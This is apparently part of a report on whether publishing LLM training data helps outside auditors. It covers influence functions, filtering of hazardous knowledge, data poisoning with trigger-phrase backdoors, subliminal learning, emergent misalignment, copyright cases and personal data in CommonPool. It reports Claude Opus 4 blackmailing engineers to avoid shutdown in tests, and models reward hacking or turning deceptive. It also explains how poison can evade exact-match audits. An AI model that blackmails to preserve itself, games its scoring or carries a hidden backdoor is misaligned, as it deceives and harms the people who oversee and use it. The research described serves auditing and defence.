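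Exact matching also fails when someone has changed a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower out of 100 for ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the match. Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for reworded test questions, can find such cases but takes far more computing.

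Indexes are becoming faster to build and need less storage. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that can reconstruct the original text, so the operator needs no separate copy. The new software builds this kind of index 18 times faster than the best earlier version and uses less than a third of the memory. A search still covers only what the developer released. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can test whether a developer left out a particular dataset, but have great difficulty showing that nothing is missing if they don't know what to test for.

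### Text the model reproduces but never saw

A model's word-for-word continuation of a long passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data, because models can complete text they were not explicitly trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing such passages from the training data and training again.

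Researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

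Near-copies in the corpus explain most of this. The researchers looked up a few of these passages at random and, for every one, found versions that differed too much for the filter to catch. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same experiment with an OLMo 2 model, notes that much of the text its model could complete was software licences and other boilerplate, which websites copy with small changes. When Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

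The researchers also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including part of a newspaper article, and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. After a little extra training on these copies, models could complete the original text, although no copy shared a long enough sequence of tokens with it to count as a match.

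A search for exact words can therefore miss the documents from which the model learned a passage. A developer could truthfully report that a search for an article found nothing, even though the model can reproduce it. Someone who wanted to hide harmful text from auditors could break it up in the same way.

### Influence functions

Data attribution tries to measure directly how a training document affects a model. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a document's influence as how much a chosen behaviour of the model would change if the document had more or less weight in training. The behaviour could be a preference for stereotyped sentences on a test, so an auditor could in principle use the method to look for the documents that made the model biased.

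The obvious way to find out is to remove one document, retrain the model and compare, but for the Olmo 3 mix that would mean 3.87 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*θ*, *z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*θ*, *z*)

Here *z* is a training document, *z′* is the text the auditor wants to explain, and *θ* is the set of model parameters. The loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇*L* gives how much the loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. The Hessian *H* describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that barely raise the average training loss.

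For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is −3 for the training document and −2 for the text to explain, and *H* is 4. The score is (−2) × (−3) / 4 = 1.5. It is positive because raising the parameter improves the model's predictions of both texts, so training on the document made the other text more likely. A document with a gradient of +3 would score −1.5, meaning that training on it made the text less likely.

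For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian *H* has 49 billion billion entries, too many to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations. The simplest, GradSim, leaves *H* out and compares only gradients. K-FAC estimates *H* for each layer from two much smaller tables of numbers, and TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients. All three still need a gradient for every document they score, and computing one takes about as much work as training on the document once. Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for corpora of trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace matches words instead.

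*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these methods find the right documents. The researchers trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without any sentences that showed a particular feature of grammar or stated a particular fact. If only the first version learned the feature or fact, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. The researchers then scored about 5 million sentences with each method and counted how many of the top ten were of the kind they had removed. The project took 1,730 processor-hours.

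The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten items were of the right kind. For words such as "himself" that refer back to a person, BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, reached 100%, while the best of the other methods reached 30%. For facts, the best result was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But with K-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both halves. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

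Most of these scores also came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "the boy hurt herself". For two of the four grammatical features, the methods did much worse without that comparison. An auditor trying to explain an ordinary chatbot answer often has no such pair.

Results for facts were no better in earlier tests on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55% of the time. In another 2025 study, TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding documents that state a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting, since BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some tests and loses on others.

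The formula itself also has weaknesses. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss, and developers rarely train large models that far. The effect of removing one document also varies with the random seed. The most serious problem for an audit of bias is that the formula scores each document separately. If 10,000 pages describe nurses as women, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they produce the bias.

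Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead people to blame or pay the wrong sources, or to remove harmless data. An auditor can check a suspicion by editing the suspect documents and retraining the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns. Fully retraining the largest Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.75 million each time, so such checks are mostly practical on small models.

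## What training data can show about other risks

Besides bias, researchers worry that training data could enable a model to teach people to make weapons, let attackers tamper with the model, or lead it to pursue aims its developer never intended. Publishing the data would help outsiders catch these problems only if they could recognise the documents responsible, which is fairly easy for some risks and close to impossible for others.

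### Hazardous knowledge

A biologist can recognise a paper about how a dangerous virus spreads, and software can find most such papers by their vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such papers before training keeps a model from learning what they contain. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and filtered the data for some of the models.

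The filter flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

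Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on questions about a biology paper when the prompt included its abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it had never learned.

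Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had a more modest result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. It scored 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the score above chance by a third (2.9 points out of 8.7). Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly.

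Auditors who label documents with AI models should be wary of judging a method by its results on test documents. In this study, giving written instructions to a large Claude model was the best of the methods tried at telling harmful test documents from harmless ones. But when the team added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than it would have had with no filter. The team suspects that the test documents, which an AI model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

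Both studies support the idea that people can recognise faults in the data, because removing documents that looked hazardous reduced the models' knowledge. Outsiders can measure this knowledge without the data by putting the same questions to the finished model, but they would need the data to check what developers say about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but that none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that developers are "incredibly secretive".

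Reading the data may also fail to explain some hazardous abilities. Anthropic warns that some knowledge with both good and bad uses could be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. An auditor would then find no distinct set of hazardous documents.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Web corpora contain many novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on such text makes models misbehave. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed text about AI, which a word filter found in 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face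 a dilemma. The AI systems behave badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other.

The team then gave each model 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one question, the AI can design its successor to follow its developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

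| Training data | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and only in the situations the documents described. Training each model took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team trained each one only once and could not measure how much the results depend on the random seed. The questions also test what a small model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a capable assistant does with real tools.

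After all four models had the same post-training, the one with added bad examples chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, reversing their earlier order. An auditor who counted stories about evil AI in the two corpora would have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can suppress a behaviour more easily when the model has seen many examples of it. The model with added good examples was still the best behaved. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

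Anthropic blames similar text for blackmail by one of its own models. In tests with invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. In a longer technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude more cautiously that the model's safety training had covered little beyond chat. In other settings, they write, the model fell back on expectations it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

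They gave models extra training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on new stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that such documents can reduce the behaviour, but weak evidence that science fiction caused it, because they did not remove the science fiction and retrain.

Auditors can therefore easily find text about AI in a corpus, but they will have difficulty drawing conclusions from it. The largest effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues came from adding a kind of document that ordinary corpora seem to lack, and an auditor is more likely to notice what a corpus contains than what is missing.

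### Planted documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in a corpus to change the behaviour of models trained on it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, almost regardless of the size of the corpus. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison.

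The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

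The pattern also held for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In these tests, the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

These results could overstate the danger to commercial models, which are larger and go through much more post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued pretraining on clean text, a similar backdoor slowly weakened. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviours might take more documents to implant.

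A random sample would almost certainly miss 250 documents in a corpus of billions. An auditor who read one from this experiment would notice it, because it breaks off into gibberish. But Souly and colleagues cite another study in which a model learned to give chosen responses to particular prompts, although these never appeared in its training data.

Access to the corpus becomes more useful once someone has noticed a problem. If users discover that a certain phrase makes a model misbehave, anyone with an index of the corpus can find in seconds which documents contain it. They can then check which websites the documents came from and whether other public corpora include them. With a private corpus, only the developer can do this.

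### Poison that needs clean data

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean data did little to weaken the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a poison work.

One of their experiments builds on an earlier finding that a model trained to answer questions about birds using obsolete names from an 1838 book may start to write like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 600 such answers, all to a user called Michael. When Michael then asked about other subjects, only 8.1% of the answers sounded like the 19th century. They repeated the training with the same 600 examples plus 20,000 in which other users received current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while it stayed low for everyone else.

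The effect also occurred with a more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples came from a collection in which an AI cheats on small tasks by exploiting how its work is scored, and each began with an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when given the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the training set was poisoned and the rest was ordinary, the rate with that instruction was 15.7%. With a normal instruction it was 4.5%, so a tester who didn't know about the special instruction would have missed the problem.

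Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned bird data, Michael's name and the task of naming birds always occur together. Training could link the old-fashioned style to either, and it mostly links it to the task, so the style doesn't carry over to other conversations. The clean examples have the same task without the style, so the only thing left to explain it is the name. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

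*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

The researchers illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it cannot explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes worked without any clean data.

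Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments covered only the fine-tuning of two small language models, so nobody knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining. If it does, an auditor could not clear a corpus by checking its parts one at a time. Suppose a developer buys examples from a contractor, and an auditor tests them by training a small model on them. The model might behave well, and the problem would appear only after the developer combined those examples with its own. This is a reason to give auditors the whole corpus, including the post-training data, though they would still need to guess which combinations to test.

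### Traits hidden in harmless data

In subliminal learning, the text contains nothing a careful reader could notice, unlike the strange names of Michael's birds. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, which the team first reported in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. Broad misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

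Clarke and colleagues combined this effect with their own. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers in the requested format, so the training data contained no German. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

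According to a summary published by Anthropic, subliminal learning occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model. Nature Asia adds that the mechanism is unclear and that most of the traits in the study were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. The effect may also depend on how researchers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Clarke and colleagues also saw it when they trained all of a model's parameters, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training went on. It is therefore uncertain how much the effect matters in commercial training.

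Where it does occur, an auditor could not find the trait by reading the training data, even with full access to it. In this unusual case, outsiders could learn more from a short record of where the data came from than from the data itself. If the developer disclosed which model wrote each set of synthetic data, the auditor could look for sets written by a close relative of the new model, and then test that relative for unwanted behaviour.

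### Narrow data with broad effects

People can recognize some harmful data by reading it, but they can't easily tell how much harm it will do. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to the abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, the models then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

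A programmer who read the training data would see that the code was insecure, but would probably expect the model only to write bad code. The flaws alone did not make models malicious. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not occur when the researchers presented the insecure code as teaching material. An auditor who scanned for security flaws would flag both datasets, although only one of them had this effect.

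*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal representations of the training data and the test questions before fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the centre of the training data, the more malicious the model's answers tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. Someone with both the data and the model could therefore predict fairly well which questions would bring out the worst answers, but this calculation is impossible with the data alone.

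Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, but its extent is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate depends on which AI model judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold. A model that fine-tuning has merely made less competent can also look misaligned.

Developers screen their training data, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An outside auditor who read or screened the same data could miss the problem for the same reasons the developer did.

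### Whether publication adds risk

Publishing a corpus could also give dangerous material to people who want to misuse it. This concern is mostly weak for text from the public web, because the material is already online and a corpus of trillions of tokens is inconvenient to search.

Publishing anything that sorts the material is the greater danger. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of technical terms from a collection of 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology, which its compilers share only with people who register. A developer that published its corpus with a label on every hazardous document would give everyone such a collection, but could easily leave the labels out.

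Letting outsiders check the filter is harder, because they need to see what it removed, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. When the filter targets hazardous text, the removed documents are the ones a malicious reader would want. LAION had the same problem with its links to abuse images, and made them harder to identify by deleting millions of lawful entries along with them. The documents removed in *Deep Ignorance* may also include enough harmless text to make the hazardous text harder to find, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little.

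Another risk comes from datasets that consist of web addresses, such as LAION's. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that the domains behind some of these addresses expire, and that whoever buys them can change what later users download. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

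Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten affected datasets before publishing, and recommended that each list include a cryptographic hash, or exact fingerprint, of every file. Several maintainers have since added hashes, and img2dataset, a popular program for downloading these collections, can now check them. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized picture, so users lose some good data in addition to the pages that disappear over time. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the content itself. For example, people who download the Olmo 3 corpus get the text that the Olmo team collected, even if the websites have since changed or disappeared.

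Keeping a corpus secret gives little protection against poisoning, because attackers can plant text on public websites without knowing exactly what a developer will collect. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Private corpora very probably include Wikipedia too.

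Publication could still help an attacker prepare for a developer's next model by showing which websites and kinds of page get through the developer's filters. However, Souly and colleagues point out that attackers have to plant their documents first, while defenders can inspect the data afterwards and adapt. They use this argument to defend publishing research on poisoning, but it also applies to publishing data. A backdoor that nobody can recognise today might be easy to find in two years, and anyone who knew how could then search a public corpus for it.

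For ordinary web text, the added risk of publishing seems too small to justify secrecy, provided the developer leaves out hazard labels and publishes the content rather than only its web addresses. But safety is a weaker reason than bias for publishing pretraining data. Outsiders could use the data to check whether a developer had removed hazardous documents, and to trace a backdoor once someone had noticed it. Most of the evidence for hidden traits and emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, so outsiders would need the post-training data, a record of which models wrote it, and the model itself to study those risks.

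## Copyright, personal data and illegal material

A developer who is legally allowed to train on a text may still have no right to publish it. Training takes place on the developer's computers, and only the model reaches the public. Publishing the corpus gives everyone a full copy of every document in it. Publishing is therefore riskier under copyright and privacy law, and it can be a crime if the corpus contains images of child abuse.

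### Copying to train and copying to publish

US copyright law gives the owner of a work separate rights to copy it and to distribute copies to the public, among others. Developers mostly defend themselves by claiming fair use, which permits some uses without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. They judge each use separately, so a company can lawfully make one copy of a book and unlawfully make another.

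Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered the copies Anthropic used for training separately from those it kept in a central library. The law firm Finnegan summarises the three main conclusions. Training on the books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books themselves. Scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

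Alsup accepted the scans because Anthropic had only replaced its print copies with more convenient digital ones, without making additional copies or redistributing any. A company that posted its scans online would lose that justification.

According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), another judge gave final approval in July 2026 to Anthropic's settlement of the claims over the pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books, but a developer who published a corpus with that many unlicensed books would run a similar risk. US courts can normally award at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that is between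 $362 million and $72 billion.

*Kadrey v. Meta* separates training from distribution even more clearly. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on thirteen authors' books was fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the authors gave no evidence of harm to the market for their books, so other authors with better evidence might win.

Meta still faces a claim that it also distributed the books. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, explains that Meta downloaded pirated collections through BitTorrent, where people downloading a file also upload pieces of it to each other. Meta argues that any uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. However, a Meta engineer had written a script to stop the software from uploading after a download finished, though apparently not during the download.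 In September 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the records of every command typed on the servers involved. Meta could therefore win on training and still lose for sharing pieces of the same books as a side effect of downloading them. A developer who publishes a corpus containing books distributes them on purpose, which is harder to defend.

Training isn't always fair use. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, to train a rival search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls this the first such ruling by a US appeals court, and notes that the search engine was not generative AI. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight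 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for holding that copyright covers the summaries. Chatbot developers can argue that, unlike Ross, they aren't copying a competitor's product to replace it.

A court in New York is now considering the same defence in the lawsuits against OpenAI. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that companies already buy licences for AI training, so training without a licence deprives copyright owners of income.

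None of these rulings decides whether a developer may publish a corpus. Their reasoning points strongly against publishing books that people pay for, because a free copy of the whole book competes directly with the original. The answer is less clear for ordinary web pages. Common Crawl and the Olmo team both distribute copies of pages they don't own, and the owner of a page that anyone can read for free has less to lose from a copy.

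### Books3 and the Pile

Books3, the Pile's collection of about 197,000 pirated books, made up about 12% of the corpus. In July 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used notices under US copyright law to get copies of the Pile taken offline. Users responded by posting versions without the offending material.

The cleaned versions are safer to share, but the Pythia models were not trained on them. An auditor who uses one is missing at least about an eighth of the training data, including most of the recent fiction. Repeating the Pythia pronoun experiment exactly requires the original corpus, including the pirated books.

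Authors could check Books3 for their work only because someone had made the dataset public, and that release itself infringed their rights.

### Licences that do not allow onward release

Permission to use a text often doesn't include permission to pass it on. One of the standard Creative Commons licences, Attribution-NoDerivatives, lets people adapt a work but not share the adapted version. A developer who cuts the headers and footers from an article under this licence can keep the result but not publish it. Similarly, Twitter's rules for researchers allowed them to share large collections of tweets only as lists of ID numbers, without the text. A news publisher that sells access to its archive has an even stronger reason to forbid buyers from publishing it, because once one developer did, no other developer would need to pay.

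Licences matter most for post-training data. Longpre and colleagues report that developers frequently use these datasets in ways the licences don't permit. They also think fair use is a weak defence here, because example answers for a chatbot are written for training. A developer who trains on them without permission is using them for their original purpose, whereas training on a news article puts something written for readers to a new purpose.

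A developer could publish everything except the documents with restrictive licences, but it would need to know which licence applies to each document, and these records are often lost.

### Personal data in CommonPool

People also have rights over information about themselves, whoever owns the copyright. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined personal information in CommonPool, the public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. In April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the entries (12.8 million). They used software to read any text in the images and flag names, card numbers and similar details. The software made many mistakes, such as treating random digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by eye and counted only real cases.

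Researchers found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, birth certificates, and credit cards showing the holder's name and security code. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

They made their most careful estimate for résumés:

1. A search for words such as "curriculum vitae" found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image.
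2. After removing illegible images, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, 805 were left.
3. The researchers searched the web for each person and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news story shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city and a university. This left 168.

Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the full set should contain about 168,000 such résumés. The researchers give a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to account for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed résumés without the expected words and the last step dropped anyone without a public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record, or the birth dates of the person's children.

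The DataComp team, which built CommonPool, tried to protect people with software that finds and blurs faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and looked at 1,445 where only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 contained a human face. At that rate, the blurring misses faces in about 109 million images (range 100 to 119 million). Most of the missed faces were tiny, so many of these people would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

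Photographs can also contain hidden data from the camera. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The researchers examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, the full dataset would contain roughly 29 million images with an exact location. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had somebody's full name in the hidden data.

The DataComp team had warned in its documentation that sensitive data was "highly likely". The audit added specific findings and numbers, and showed that the main safeguard let some of this data through. But the audit is also good evidence that publishing the data exposed people, because anyone else could have done the same search.

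Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is on a public website. Anyone who collects it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Collecting health data and some other sensitive kinds requires a stronger justification. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt information that people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption doesn't cover CommonPool because an automatic crawler can't determine whether the person in a picture chose to publish it, but this is their interpretation and not a court ruling.

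A developer who trains privately on the same images must follow these rules too. Publishing makes compliance harder, because everyone who downloads the data and trains on it takes on legal duties toward the people in it. The usual defence of publishing web text, that it is already online, is weaker for personal data, because a published corpus keeps old résumés and photographs available after people take them down.

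### Why erasure fails once copies circulate

The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have their data erased. Suppose a woman learns that CommonPool links to a scan of her résumé. She can ask the website that hosts the scan to delete it, but other sites may have copies. Of the 168 résumés, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site. She can also ask the DataComp team to remove the entry, which protects her from people who download the dataset later, but neither request affects people who already have the image.

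The GDPR requires whoever disclosed the data to pass an erasure request on to the recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The DataComp datasets had more than 2.2 million downloads when Hong and colleagues wrote. Many must have been repeats or partial copies, but even if only one in a thousand led to a lasting copy, 2,200 people or organisations would have to act on every request, and nobody has a list of them.

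Honouring an erasure request could draw attention to the person who made it, because anyone who compared the old and new versions of the dataset would see that their entry had gone. LAION hid the entries it needed to delete by removing millions of harmless ones as well, but a team that receives erasure requests one at a time can't do that for each of them.

People can ask for their data to be removed only if they know it is in the dataset. LAION-5B's creators offered a search tool so that people could look for pictures of themselves, but strangers could use it to look for them too. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for help, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

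A developer that keeps its corpus private knows where its copies are, so it can at least delete a person's data from all of them and leave it out of the next training run. This does not erase the data completely, because an existing model may have memorised some of it, and Longpre and colleagues describe methods for removing data from a trained model as unreliable.

### Material that nobody may distribute

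Distributing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in nearly every country, whatever the purpose. One reason to audit an image corpus is to find such images, but a developer who publishes the corpus before checking it could commit that crime.

A developer can search the corpus and remove abuse images before publishing it. If the developer trained on the images before removing them, the published corpus is lawful but lacks the part of the training data that an auditor wanted to check. The auditor can look for images the developer missed, but has to trust the developer about what it found. The developer also has to do a competent audit before outsiders can lawfully start theirs. LAION's experience suggests that this is a lot to expect, since it filtered its links before release and still published some that led to abuse images.

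Text raises the problem less often, because few texts are illegal merely to possess. But some captions in CommonPool explained how to buy credit card and social security numbers. The people best placed to inspect a corpus for such material, and above all for abuse images, are those the law allows to handle it, and they don't need the developer to publish the corpus.

### Publishing links instead of content

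LAION and the DataComp team published links instead of images, so they didn't host copies of other people's pictures, but the pictures gradually disappear. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, about a year after its release, they got 90.7% of it.

Every image in CommonPool was available in March 2023, because the DataComp team left out any that failed to download. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked for their software, a loss of about 11% a year. If that rate continues, half the dataset will be gone within six years of its creation.

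About 35% of the failures came from dead links. In another 19%, the website refused access. Some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the sites were probably blocking automated downloads. More than half of the missing images came from sites where no image in the sample would download.

The missing images were only slightly larger than the rest and showed only slightly more faces, so an auditor can probably still estimate the share of women in the dataset well. An auditor looking for a rare fault is more likely to miss it, because the few images that show it may be among the missing ones. Two auditors working a year apart would also examine different collections, and neither would have the one the model was trained on.

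The decay is partly a benefit, because when somebody deletes a photograph, later users of the list can't download it from that address. This is a crude form of erasure, but the caption stays in the dataset and may include the person's name.

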